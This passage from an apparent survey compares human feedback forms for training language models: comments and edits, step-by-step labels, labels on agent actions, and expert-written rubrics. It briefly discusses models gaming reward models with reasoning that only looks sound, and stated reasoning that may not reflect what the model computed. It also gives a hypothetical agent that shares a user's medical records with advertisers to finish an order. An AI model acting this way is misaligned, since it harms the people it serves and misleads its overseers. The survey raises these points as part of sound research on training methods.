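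Wang and colleagues used this data to train two models, one to write comments and one to edit an answer using up to three comments. After learning by imitation, the editing model returned about 30% of answers unchanged. The researchers suspect this happened because, as described above, copying the original already gets most words of the correction right. They fixed it with reinforcement learning, using a reward model trained to prefer a good edit to a bad edit or no edit.

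They tried several versions of the system on answers by Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B, an NVIDIA model. Both benchmarks in the table use automatic grading, and higher is better:

| System | Easy prompts (AlpacaEval) | Hard prompts (Arena Hard) |
|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 57.6 | 85.0 |
| Nemotron comments on and edits its own answers | 64.6 | 84.6 |
| Editing model trained without comments | 67.4 | 84.5 |
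| Comment and editing models, imitation only | 64.4 | 86.4 |
| Comment and editing models, with reinforcement learning | 62.8 | 87.0 |

The third and fourth rows differ only in whether the editing model had comments. Comments made the results worse on easy prompts and better on hard ones. This makes sense, since a model can improve a simple answer without comments but may not find the bug in a complicated program. But the scores on hard prompts have margins of error of about 1.5 points either way, so a difference of 1.9 points is only suggestive.

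The gain also depends on how good the original answers were. The same two models raised the weaker Llama 3.3 70B's score on the hard prompts from 62.4 to 74.8.

A larger version of the system gives a stronger result. It edits eight draft answers, using 16 comments on each, and a reward model picks the best one. This scored 91.0 on the hard prompts, compared with 88.5 for picking the best of 16 unedited answers, which used about as much computation. In a small test with human judges, a version of this larger system did better than plain Nemotron on 16 prompts, worse on 7, and about the same on 21. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 9% of the time.

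The commenting and editing described so far happen after a user asks a question, so they don't train the model that wrote the original answers. Wang and colleagues therefore trained Nemotron to imitate the final answers, and its score on hard prompts rose from 85.0 to 88.4 without any commenting or editing of its new answers. A reward model had also selected the answers used for training, so we can't say how much of the 3.4-point gain came from the comments and edits.

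### Comments as a check on a reward model's reasons

Written comments can also improve the reward model. Some newer reward models write out their reasons before choosing between two answers. Developers usually train them by reinforcement learning, rewarding each choice that matches the labeler's. But with only two options, a model can easily make the right choice for a bad reason. A reward model that picks Answer B because it is shorter gets the same reward as one that picks it after identifying the overdose.

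*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba, 2026) measured how common this is by comparing models' reasons with the labelers' written comments in HelpSteer3. In 26% of the cases where Gemini 2.5 Pro made the right choice, its reasons didn't match the labelers'. For a specialized 7-billion-parameter reward model, the figure was 44%. These numbers probably overstate the problem, since a sound reason that the labeler didn't mention also counts as a mismatch.

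They then changed the reward to

R = 0 if the choice is wrong, and R = 1 + λ·M if it is right

where λ is a weight between 0 and 1. M is 1 if the reasons match the human comment well enough and 0 otherwise. To decide this, GPT-5-mini extracts the main points from both texts and calculates an F1 score, which combines the share of the model's points that the labeler also made with the share of the labeler's points that the model found. M is 1 if F1 is above 0.5. For example, if the model makes three points, the labeler makes two, and they have one in common, F1 is 0.4 and the model earns no bonus.

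To test whether GPT-5-mini could judge the reasons without a human comment, the researchers labeled 49 sets of reasons by hand. GPT-5-mini judged 49% of them correctly by itself and 86% when it compared them with the human comment. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 73% to 92%. The sample is small, but this is some of the most direct evidence that labelers' comments contain information that a strong model doesn't already have.

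Most preference datasets have no comments. When the researchers gave the bonus only on pairs that had comments, the reward model was worse than with no bonus at all, apparently because training rewarded different things in the two sets of pairs. So they had to train another model to estimate the bonus for the remaining pairs, and keep updating it as the reward model changed.

A 7-billion-parameter reward model trained with written comments averaged 63.4% on seven tests of choosing the better answer, against 61.6% for the same model trained without them. (The paper prints 64.8% for the first average, which doesn't match its seven scores.) The difference was more noticeable when the researchers used each reward model to train a language model. Four AI judges preferred the answers from the comment-based training 52% of the time and the others 39%. The preferred answers were also shorter, so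 the judges weren't just rewarding length.

### Which form suits which task?

Each experiment above tested one or two kinds of feedback on one kind of task. Two other studies compared several kinds more systematically, without human labelers.

In *Diverse AI Feedback for Large Language Model Alignment*, Yu, Lin and colleagues (2025) had AI models supply critiques (written comments), refinements (improved answers) and preferences for question answering, dialogue and summarization. They calculated how much information each kind added and found that critiques were best for tasks with low uncertainty, refinements for medium, and preferences for high. Training on a mix matched to the task also beat using any single kind.

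The painkiller limit is a settled fact, so a reviewer can explain exactly what is wrong in a comment. But there are many good ways to console a friend who has lost a job, and picking the kinder-sounding of two messages is easier than explaining what the ideal one would contain.

But the pattern may not carry over to people. A model can write a critique almost as easily as it can state a preference, but a critique takes a labeler much longer. An ordinary labeler may also have to guess at a question that a pharmacist could answer with little uncertainty.

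The second study, *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025), returns to Jeon and colleagues' idea that every kind of feedback is a choice from a set of options. It tested six kinds: ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, "descriptions" and comparisons between descriptions. The tests used ten simulated environments, including walking robots and cars on a highway. A program generated all the feedback from the true reward and from expert agents for each task. The researchers trained a separate reward model on 10,000 examples of each kind, then used each model to train a new agent.

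In every environment, some other kind of feedback did at least as well as comparisons. Descriptions and comparisons between descriptions were usually the best, and descriptions held up well when the researchers added random errors to the feedback. Demonstrations were best for a swimming robot. Averaging all six reward models matched the best single model in one environment but did no better than the average single model in another, so collecting every kind of feedback isn't a safe default.

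The "descriptions" contain no words, so this result doesn't show that written comments help. Each one is a numerical score for a group of similar moments, such as a robot leaning forward with one leg raised, and the program computed it from the true reward. A human labeler couldn't give such exact scores. Descriptions also score single moments, whereas a comparison gives one choice between two stretches of up to 50 steps, so descriptions may have succeeded partly because they contain more precise information.

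The corrections were also better than real ones would be, because an expert agent produced them and Metz and colleagues kept only those that improved on the original. They then used each correction as a preference pair, which discards most of what a correction could convey. The comparison used the same number of examples for every kind of feedback, so it doesn't account for how many choices a person could make in the time it takes to write one demonstration. They leave both real human feedback and language models to future work.

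### Do the choices already hold most of the information?

The main evidence against paying for comments comes from *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback*. It analyzed *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a companion dataset to the comments and edits described above, and found that choices contained most of the information about which answer the majority preferred.

The survey first predicted the majority's choice on each pair from one labeler's choice, then added her score, and then her written reasons. Each kind of feedback got credit only for improving on the previous step's prediction. There are several reasons to think this method favored choices.

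For one thing, the labeler's own vote is part of the majority. If three labelers ignored the answers and tossed coins, each labeler's vote would still match the majority 75% of the time. Each vote would then provide 0.19 bits of information about the majority's choice and none about the answers.

The target is itself a single choice between two responses, so it contains at most one bit of information. If a labeler agrees with the majority 90% of the time, her choice already provides about 0.53 bits, which leaves at most 0.47 bits for her score and reasons combined. A comment such as "The limit is eight tablets, not sixteen" could be very useful to the model, but this measure counts it only if it improves the guess about which response the majority chose.

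The order of the choices and comments also affects how informative each one looks. If a labeler's choice and comment both show that she prefers B, that information is credited entirely to the choice because it comes first. If the survey had started with the comments, they would probably have looked much more informative and the choices less so.

Finally, the method may have missed some of what the comments say. The survey used a small language model to convert each comment into 384 numbers, then fed these to a simple statistical classifier. The classifier can easily miss the difference between "eight tablets" and "sixteen tablets" in those numbers, but it can hardly misread a choice recorded as 0 or 1. This may put comments at a disadvantage, although the survey argues that using the same classifier throughout keeps the comparison fair.

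The survey's other tests produced results more favorable to comments, but they also have weaknesses. Written reasons predicted how strongly a labeler preferred an answer, but someone who has just chosen "slightly better" on a form may simply repeat it in her explanation. Another test found a slight similarity between how the comments on two answers differed and how the answers themselves differed. The similarity averaged 0.07, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, compared with 0.00 when the researchers shuffled the comments. The survey also says that comments explain why labelers disagree, but its test of disagreement used only the text of the answers.

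A developer who only wants to know which of two answers most people prefer should probably collect more choices before paying for comments. Even for that goal, though, the developer needs to know how much a model can learn from a comment about other pairs, and the analysis measures only what the comment reveals about the pair it describes. The Alibaba experiment comes closer to testing this because it used HelpSteer3 pairs that the reward model hadn't seen in training. The model chose the better answer 71.3% of the time after learning from choices alone and 73.8% after learning from choices and comments.

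## When is it worth labeling each step of reasoning or action?

Some answers end in a result that a computer can check, such as a number. Suppose a user says that the daily limit for a painkiller is 4 grams and that each tablet contains 500 milligrams, and asks how many tablets she can take. A model writes:

1. 4 grams is 2,000 milligrams.
2. Each tablet contains 250 milligrams.
3. 2,000 ÷ 250 = 8, so the limit is eight tablets.

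The first two lines are wrong, but the errors cancel, so the answer is correct. Outcome supervision, which trains a model on a judgment of the final result, rewards this solution as much as a sound one. The model may later repeat only the second error and calculate 4,000 ÷ 250 = 16 tablets, which is double the limit.

Process supervision means training on step labels, which are separate judgments of each step. Step labels are similar to span labels on finished answers, except that each step builds on the ones before it, so one bad step can spoil those that follow.

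### Marking the first mistake

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) compared the two approaches in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, using GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Labelers saw a problem, a reference solution and the model's solution. They marked the first step that contained an incorrect statement or that the model would have to undo to reach the right answer. The researchers counted the steps before the mark as correct and the rest as incorrect, which gave them 9,856 step labels from 1,560 solutions.

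To make the most of their budget, the researchers used only problems where the model's most common answer was wrong. Only 21 of 91 applicants passed the labeling test, and the work of four was later discarded. The researchers also stopped asking labelers to correct the faulty step, partly because the corrections kept moving closer to the reference solution when the model had taken a different, valid approach.

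They trained one reward model on the step labels and another only on whether final answers were right. The language model then wrote 96 solutions to each test problem, and one of the reward models helped choose among them. The final answer was wrong 14.1% of the time with the step-trained reward model and 14.8% with the answer-trained one. Among right answers, 3.5% had a faulty step with the step-trained model and 4.4% with the answer-trained one. Neither difference means much. The step-trained model had also started as a copy of the answer-trained one, so it had learned from both kinds of label.

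The reward model trained on final-answer labels had apparently learned to check steps without step labels. Its predictions matched the step labels 85% of the time and the final-answer labels 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a correct step is easier for the model than working out the answer in advance.

Results were worse when a model was rewarded directly for right answers, without a reward model. It got about as many answers right as a model trained to imitate human solutions, but 19.8% of its right answers had a faulty step, compared with 11.4% for the imitation-trained model. One solution to a problem about face masks included the step "there are 2 days in a day" but still had the right answer.

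Those two percentages are rough, because labelers often disagreed about whether the reasoning behind a right answer was correct. Two labelers gave the same verdict on 87% of these solutions, but their kappa of 0.34 implies that chance alone would have produced about 80% agreement. Kappa was 0.915 on the training data, where many solutions had an obvious mistake because they ended in a wrong answer. Human step labels were therefore least reliable when wrong steps led to a right answer, which checking the final answer also misses.

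### PRM800K

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), from OpenAI, repeated the comparison with about 80 times as many step labels and harder problems, taken from a set of competition mathematics called MATH. Labelers marked steps as positive, negative or neutral, with neutral for steps that were valid but unhelpful or slightly misleading. In nearly all of the data, they stopped at the first negative step. They knew the correct final answer but didn't see a worked solution, since seeing one might have biased them toward one method. The dataset, PRM800K, has 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

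The researchers mostly chose solutions that ended in a wrong answer but that their current reward model scored highly. The reward model had almost certainly misjudged a step in each of these, so labeling the steps could help correct it. They retrained the reward model after each of ten rounds. In a simulation, choosing solutions this way made labels about 2.6 times as useful as choosing at random. As a result, however, only 14% of the solutions ended in the right answer, so few resembled the painkiller calculation above.

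To compare whole solutions, Lightman and colleagues multiplied the reward model's probabilities that each step was correct:

score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

When a solution's score is the product of its step scores, ten steps at 0.99 each give 0.90. If one of them drops to 0.10, the score falls to 0.09, so a single bad step is enough to give the whole solution a low score. Multiplying also penalizes length, since thirty steps at 0.99 give only 0.74.

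The reward model trained on step labels picked a solution with the right answer for 78.2% of 500 test problems, choosing from up to 1,860 solutions per problem. A reward model trained on final answers did only slightly better than taking the most common answer. On 234 questions from newly released science and mathematics exams, the step-trained model was right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the answer-trained model and 61.3% for taking the most common answer.

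The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a more controlled test on smaller models. They used their large reward model in place of human labelers, and had it label the same solutions either step by step or with a single verdict. Training on step labels gave better results at every dataset size.

### Why the two studies disagree

Uesato and colleagues found that step labels barely changed the number of right answers. Lightman and colleagues found a large improvement, and they attribute the difference to scale. In their simulation, a few step labels did about as well as many final-answer labels, and step labels outperformed final-answer labels as the dataset grew.

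*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) suggests instead that final-answer labels work well enough on GSM8K because its problems are easy and take few steps. With one of the models tested, a reward model trained on step labels beat one trained on final-answer labels by 1.4 percentage points on GSM8K and by 4.1 on competition problems. But the reward model trained on final-answer labels was already right on 91.8% of GSM8K, which left little room to improve. Training on step labels removed about 17% of the remaining errors on GSM8K and only 7% on the competition problems. The explanation based on scale therefore seems better supported.

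The OpenAI study also tested only how well a reward model picks from finished solutions. It didn't use the reward model to train the model that wrote them. Uesato and colleagues did, and final-answer error was 12.9% when the reward model was trained on step labels and 12.7% when it was trained on final answers.

### Estimating step labels without people

*Math-Shepherd* replaced the labelers with repeated attempts to finish the solution. The method takes a partial solution, has a model complete it several times, and counts how many completions reach the known right answer. The label for the last step in the partial solution can be

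- hard: 1 if any completion is right, and 0 otherwise;
- soft: the share of completions that are right.

For example, if two of eight completions are right, the hard label is 1 and the soft label is 0.25.

This method measures whether a step can lead to the right answer, not whether the step is true. In the painkiller example, most completions after line 1 would give four tablets, which is wrong. After line 2, nearly all would divide 2,000 by 250 and get the correct answer, eight. The method would therefore approve line 2, even though it is the more dangerous of the two errors.

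Wang and colleagues labeled 160 GSM8K steps by hand and compared them with hard labels, which mark a step as good if any completion from it reaches the right answer. With four completions per step, the hard labels matched 86% of the hand labels. More completions made the match worse because they gave bad steps more chances to reach the right answer by luck. If each completion from a bad step has a 10% chance of being right, at least one of four will be right 34% of the time, and at least one of eight 57%.

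Even so, the labels were useful for training. A reward model trained on them gave a 7-billion-parameter model a reward after each step, and the model's accuracy rose from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on competition problems. With a reward model trained on answers instead, accuracy reached 81.8% on GSM8K and 31.3% on competition problems.

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from Alibaba, compared three sources of step labels. The researchers tested whether a reward model trained on each source could find the first error in a solution, using an F1 score that combines its accuracy on flawed and on sound solutions. They also had each model pick the best of eight solutions.

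| Source of step labels | Training examples | Finding errors, GSM8K | Finding errors, olympiad problems | Finding errors, average of four sets | Right answers, best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 68.2 | 50.7 | 56.5 | 64.9% |
| Another language model | 860,000 | 60.9 | 39.4 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Repeated completions | 860,000 | 74.0 | 19.4 | 40.1 | 65.9% |

Human labels were much better for finding errors in hard problems, even though people had labeled fewer examples, all from MATH. They gave no advantage in picking right answers, and none of the three reward models beat choosing the most common answer, which scored 66.2%. In this test, the human labels would therefore have greatly helped a developer who needs sound reasoning, perhaps for a tutoring program, but not one who needs only right answers.

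Developers can improve the cheaper sources by combining them. Zhang and colleagues kept only the examples where the other language model and the completions indicated the same location for the error. This left about 40% of the data, and a reward model trained on it found errors about as well as one trained on all of the language model's labels.

### Where human step labels still matter

For problems with checkable answers, much of the field now rewards the answer directly. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, credit this approach with most of the progress in openly published mathematical models, and report that step rewards have contributed little to that progress. Researchers who still want a reward model for steps now often train it without step labels. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a model judge each step and then predict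 whether the whole solution is right, and rewards the model only for the prediction. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) uses neither step labels nor known answers.

These methods save a lot of labor, but the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that automatic step labels can still be worse than human ones. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) reports that labels from completions also depend heavily on which model writes the completions.

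Checking a proof means checking its steps, because there is no final number to check. For *Hard2Verify*, mathematical experts, most with advanced degrees, labeled 1,860 steps in 200 solutions to recent olympiad-level problems. Most of the problems asked for proofs. The work took over 500 hours, including three rounds of review, or about two and a half hours per solution and 16 minutes per step.

Pandit and colleagues used these labels to test automatic judges. GPT-5 scored 86.5% on individual steps, where guessing would score 50%. A 72-billion-parameter reward model built to judge steps scored 55.8%, because weaker judges approved nearly everything. Newer models may do better, but developers need expert labels to find out. In mathematics, formal proof checkers may reduce the need for these labels. *LeanPRM* (2026) bases its step labels for written proofs on Lean, a program that verifies formal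 proofs.

### Labeling what an agent does

An agent is a model that carries out a longer task by using tools, such as a web browser or a company's files. Some of its steps have effects outside the conversation. Suppose an agent is reordering a user's painkillers from an online pharmacy. The order form offers free delivery to customers who share their medical records with advertisers. The agent agrees to share the user's records, and the right tablets arrive at the lowest price.

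Checking the outcome would miss the problem, and using repeated completions to score each step would make it worse, because ticking the box leads to more successful orders. In mathematics, a wrong step usually makes a right answer less likely, but Uesato and colleagues warned that in other fields, bad behavior can help a model get a highly rated result. Human step labels are therefore more valuable for agents than for school mathematics.

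Some actions don't need a labeler. As *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* notes, a program can check a tool call against its results or the state of the system. Such a check would confirm that the pharmacy received the order, but not that the user would have agreed to share her records. It is also often unclear whether an action was a good move at the time, so developers have to estimate this from how the task turns out, as *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes. A labeler can judge whether the user allowed an action without waiting for the outcome.

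*When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026) collected step-level labels for agents that operate a computer. An experienced labeler first removed uninformative steps, such as clicks on empty parts of the screen. Three people then independently labeled each remaining action as aligned or as one of three kinds of misaligned action, and the majority label was used. Labeling 2,264 actions from 558 tasks took nearly 6,800 judgments. Agreement between labelers, measured by kappa, was 0.84, far above the 0.34 for spotting faulty reasoning behind right answers in GSM8K. Kappa depends on the mix of cases, though, and could be lower where misaligned actions are rare.

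Labelers can also correct the steps. For *Mobile-R1* (2025), a project on agents that operate phones, labelers checked the agent's written reasoning, its description of the next action, and the command it issued. They rewrote reasoning that was wrong or redundant and corrected faulty commands.

Deciding what counts as one step is harder for an agent's actions than for a calculation with numbered lines. A step could be a single click, a command to a tool, or a whole job that one agent hands to another. In *Annotrace*, Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues (2026) say that researchers who study agents' failures usually build their own labeling tool and then throw it away, and they offer a shared one. In their test, two models labeling the same records agreed 91% of the time, with a kappa of 0.82. In *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (2026), three models that sorted agents' actions into categories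 reached a kappa of 0.76 on one set of records and 0.84 on another, and agreed less on finer categories. But models can agree because they make the same mistakes, so these figures don't replace a comparison with people's labels.

High agreement also doesn't show that training on the labels makes an agent behave better, and none of these figures measure that.

The cost of review depends heavily on which actions a labeler has to examine. At *Hard2Verify*'s 16 minutes per step, a task with 50 actions would take over 13 hours to review. Most clicks are surely much quicker to judge than a line of an olympiad proof, but someone still has to find the few that matter. OpenAI could find useful cases for PRM800K by looking for wrong answers that its reward model rated highly. A similar search would miss the pharmacy order, because the order succeeded.

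### Do step labels reward reasoning that only looks good?

A step-level reward model scores what the language model writes, so the language model may learn to write steps that only look sound. *VeriGate* (2026) makes this argument against step rewards, saying that a learned judge can be biased or exploited, whereas a trustworthy check of the final answer is hard to fool. The weak judges in *Hard2Verify* show how easily this could happen, since a judge that approves nearly every step will also reward wrong steps that are stated confidently.

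A result in *Math-Shepherd* fits this worry. Before reinforcement learning, choosing solutions with the step-trained reward model solved 37.3% of competition problems, while taking the most common answer solved 35.1%. After the language model had trained on step rewards, it solved more problems, but the reward model's choices were right less often than the most common answer (41.1% versus 42.3%). Wang and colleagues think the language model had become too strong for the reward model to supervise. The language model might also have learned to exploit the reward model's errors.

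The main evidence on the other side is that rewarding only the final answer doesn't produce sound reasoning either. In the DeepMind study, a model trained this way still made faulty steps in 12.4% of the solutions that reached the right answer, even when a reward model helped choose the solutions. The figure fell to 5.5% when that reward model also supplied the training reward. The reward model was itself trained on final answers, but it had learned to check steps. Lightman and colleagues add that step labels directly reward reasoning that people endorse, while rewarding results can teach a model to exploit the way results are measured.

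But the 12.4% and 5.5% figures come from people reading the solutions, and they too could mistake a step that only looks right for a correct one. The evidence therefore shows that step-based rewards reduce the errors people can see, but not how they affect the errors people miss.

Whether written steps need to reflect how the model actually reasoned depends on what they are for. A proof is good if every line is valid, however the model arrived at it. But readers use an agent's stated reasons to judge why it acted, and Uesato and colleagues caution that written reasoning may not reflect the computation inside the model, especially where deception is possible. If labelers rewrite an agent's reasons, as they did for *Mobile-R1*, the agent may learn to give better explanations without making better choices. Labels on actions are less exposed to this problem, because an action such as ticking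 a box that shares the user's medical records has the same effect whatever reason the agent gives.

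## Can experts write the marking criteria instead of judging each answer?

An expert who labels answers has to read every one. A rubric lets her do most of the thinking once, before there are any answers. She lists criteria for a prompt and gives each a weight, positive for things a good answer should contain and negative for things it should avoid. A language model, the marker, then reads each answer and decides which criteria it meets.

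Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, write the score as

score = Σ wₖ·vₖ / Σ max(wₖ, 0)

where wₖ is the weight of criterion k, and vₖ is 1 if the marker decides that the answer meets it and 0 otherwise. The lower sum includes only the positive weights, so a perfect answer scores 1, or 100%. A pharmacist might write this rubric for the painkiller question:

| Criterion | Weight | Does A meet it? | Does B meet it? |
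|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the limit as eight tablets a day | +6 | No | Yes |
| Warns against drinking alcohol | +3 | No | No |
| Has a friendly tone | +1 | Yes | No |
| Gives a limit above eight tablets | −10 | Yes | No |

Answer B earns 6 of a possible 10 points, or 60%. Answer A earns 1 point for its tone and loses 10 for the dose, so it scores −90%. The error-type rewards described earlier gave A and B the same total, because A's harmless sentences made up for the dangerous one. Here the pharmacist has decided in advance that a kind tone can't make up for a double dose. B's score also shows that B could be much better, which a preference for B over A wouldn't show.

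Experts seem to accept each other's criteria. For *PRBench* (2025), finance and law experts wrote criteria with weights from −10 to 10, and an independent expert agreed with them on the criteria's validity 93.9% of the time. But approving someone else's criterion is easier than thinking of it yourself, so two experts starting from scratch could still write quite different lists.

### One rubric, many answers

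Suppose the pharmacist charges $100 an hour. If she spends six minutes judging each answer, each judgment costs $10. If she spends an hour writing a rubric instead, the cost per answer depends on how many answers developers grade with it.

In a typical training method, the model writes 16 answers each time it is given a prompt. Going through the prompts five times produces 80 answers to mark with the same rubric, at $1.25 each. Eight such training runs, perhaps on successive versions of the model, bring the total to 640 answers and lower the cost to about 16 cents each. A preference comparison is harder to reuse because it applies only to the two answers the labeler read.

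The marker adds little to this cost. In an experiment in *Autorubric* (2026), marking about 12,800 answers over 50 training steps cost about $12, or roughly a tenth of a cent per answer. A marker 20 times as expensive would add about 2 cents per answer.

Writing the criteria may take longer than an hour. For *LexRubric* (2026), three legal experts worked on each of 872 tasks, at a total cost of about $154,000. Each task therefore cost about $177 for a reference answer and some 19 criteria, or 28 cents an answer if spread over 640 answers. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), a report on the training-data industry by 科技迷M (2026), describes similar tasks that take several hours each. According to the report, AI companies have paid professionals billions of dollars in total for such criteria.

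In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026), twenty clinicians wrote rubrics for checking the notes that an AI system makes during medical appointments. Each clinician first picked the best and worst of several notes on the same appointment. Both notes were then marked three times using the clinician's rubric. To pass, the rubric had to give the best note a lowest score that was higher than the worst note's highest score. Only about half of the rubrics passed.

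An accepted rubric took 17.7 minutes to write on average, or $29.50 at $100 an hour. The project used 1,646 rubrics and applied each one to 70 notes from seven versions of the system, so writing the rubrics cost about 42 cents a note. Including the accepted rubrics that nobody used, the cost was about 80 cents a note.

The notes also show that a rubric can become less useful over time, because it can't do much to improve answers once most of them satisfy it. In the last three versions of the system, the median score was about 95% and at least a quarter of the scores were 100%.

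### Training on physicians' criteria

The best-known set of expert rubrics is OpenAI's HealthBench (Arora, Wei and colleagues, 2025), which contains 5,000 health conversations and about 48,000 criteria written by 262 physicians with experience in 60 countries. GPT-4.1 marked answers against these criteria. Physicians also judged whether some of the same answers met the criteria, and GPT-4.1's macro F1 against their judgments was 0.71, where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0.5. GPT-4.1 agreed with the physicians roughly as closely as they agreed with each other.

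OpenAI designed HealthBench for testing models. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used it for training as well. They trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts, mostly by reinforcement learning, and tested them on 1,000 others, using the physicians' criteria to score the results:

| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
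| Marker's overall rating from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| The same, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
| Rubrics written by a model | 32.0% |
| Rubrics written by physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubrics written by a model that saw reference answers | 35.9% |

Physicians' rubrics raised the score by 10.9 points compared with asking GPT-4o-mini for an overall rating without guidance, but by only 3.1 points compared with giving it a reference answer. Some of both gains may come from learning how GPT-4o-mini marks, since it marked the answers in both training and testing.

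Imitation came last even though experts had written the answers, perhaps partly because those answers weren't written to satisfy the rubrics. Tkachenko and colleagues found that the physicians' example answers in HealthBench don't score highly on the physicians' own criteria.

In the rubric rows of the table, the marker read the whole rubric and gave one rating from 1 to 10 instead of adding up points. Gunjal and colleagues found that this usually worked better than fixed weights. With rubrics written by a model, removing the labels for each criterion's importance did not lower the score, which was 38.8% without them and 37.2% with them. A capable marker can presumably tell that the dose matters more than the tone. But the pharmacist loses some control, because she no longer decides how many points an answer should lose for a double dose.

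### Can a model write the criteria too?

In the table above, a model's rubrics did as well as the physicians' when the model had reference answers to work from, and about 4 points worse when it didn't. This suggests that the model needed expert knowledge, but not in the form of a rubric. But someone still had to write the reference answers, which may take as long as writing criteria.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, found a much larger advantage for people. They collected 1,147 pairs of answers with known human preferences and had annotators write short rubrics from the prompts alone. Models then had to pick the preferred answer with no rubric, with a rubric they wrote themselves, or with the human one:

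| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

The gap was widest on safety. One method scored about 25% there with Gemini 3 Flash's own rubrics and 91% with human ones, because the models often failed to write criteria for when to refuse.

Model-written rubrics also treated impossible requests as possible. One prompt asked for code to convert every possible database query from one language to another. The human-written rubric required the answer to say this was impossible. The model's rubric instead required particular software libraries, so it favored an answer that falsely claimed to handle every case.

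Models did not become more accurate when they wrote more criteria for themselves. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy was 48.0% with four of its own rubrics and 46.8% with 32. With human criteria, Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% using two per prompt and 85.3% using eight. An expert with little time could therefore still help a lot by writing two criteria per prompt.

These numbers exaggerate the gap for ordinary questions. Zhang and colleagues deliberately kept hard pairs, such as those where the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident. They also tested the rubrics only for judging answers, without using them to train a model. Training uses thousands of answers, so a rubric that misjudges the hardest ones might still improve the model on average.

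Models do better in comparisons on less selective material. Shah and colleagues had OpenAI's o3 write rubrics for the clinical notes, at a cost of about 2 cents per rubric. They measured how similarly two rubrics ranked the same notes with Kendall's tau, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order. For the early versions of the system, two clinicians' rubrics agreed more with each other (0.47 to 0.57) than with o3's (0.34 to 0.44). For the last three versions, the clinicians' rubrics agreed with each other at 0.38 to 0.43 and with o3's at 0.42 to 0.46.

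But most notes were good by then, so there was little difference in quality to rank them by. The maker of the system also funded the study and employs some of the researchers. The researchers say similar rankings don't mean o3 can replace clinicians, since two rubrics can put notes in the same order for different reasons.

Model-written rubrics also tend to be lenient. In *PanCanBench* (2026), a test of 22 models on questions about pancreatic cancer, scores were 17.9 points higher with AI-written rubrics than with human-curated ones, though 18 of the models moved by one place or less in the ranking. *RUBAS* (2026), a project on training agents to act safely, found that rubrics became stricter after people revised them. A lenient rubric may be good enough for choosing between two models, but in training it stops rewarding improvement too soon.

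An example from Gunjal and colleagues shows how this can happen. The question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a patient whose blood is dangerously acidic. The standard formula gives 780 units, but the safe first dose is about 150. GPT-4o's rubric gives 5 points for using the formula and 5 for the safe dose, out of 22. An answer that recommended all 780 units would earn nothing for the safe dose or for explaining why to give less, and it would lose 1 point for ignoring the risk. It could still earn 5 points for the formula and 3 for using the patient's details correctly, for a total of 7 out of 22, or 32%. A physician would surely have penalized the wrong dose more heavily.

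Better methods can bring model-written rubrics somewhat closer to experts' rubrics. *Rubricon* has a model write five rubrics, then adds and removes criteria based on how answers from strong and weak models score. Across four sets of tasks, the resulting rankings of eight models' answers had an average correlation of 0.43 with the rankings from experts' rubrics, compared with 0.39 for the best earlier method.

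Training on HealthBench prompts with the new rubrics also raised a 9-billion-parameter model's score 3.2 points more than training with the earlier method's rubrics did. Tkachenko and colleagues didn't train a model on the physicians' rubrics for comparison. They still recommend that experts review every rubric, which would be much quicker than writing one.

### Rules for every prompt

Developers can also write general principles that apply to all prompts. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) treats these principles as a prior, an assumption made before seeing the prompt about which criteria are likely to matter.

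General rules are cheap to reuse, but they can't cover details specific to one prompt, such as a limit of eight tablets. Gunjal and colleagues tried applying a fixed list of criteria, such as "response is concise", to every prompt, and the list did worse than criteria written for each prompt. General rules make more sense for behavior that should be the same for every prompt, such as not threatening the user.

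DeepMind wrote 23 rules of this kind, including one against threats, for a chatbot called Sparrow (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022). Labelers chatted with the model and tried to make it break a particular rule, then recorded whether it had. The researchers used these labels to train a reward model to predict violations of each rule. They then trained Sparrow on its scores combined with those of a reward model based on preference comparisons. When people tried to trick Sparrow, it broke the rules 8% of the time. The original model broke them about three times as often.

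Sparrow still needed people to label conversations. In Constitutional AI (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), Anthropic replaced human labels for harmlessness with AI feedback. The researchers wrote a short list of principles, called a constitution. The model answered prompts designed to provoke harmful replies, criticized each answer against a principle, and rewrote it. After learning to imitate the rewritten answers, it compared pairs of new answers and chose the one that better followed a principle. The researchers then trained a reward model on these choices and on human comparisons for helpfulness.

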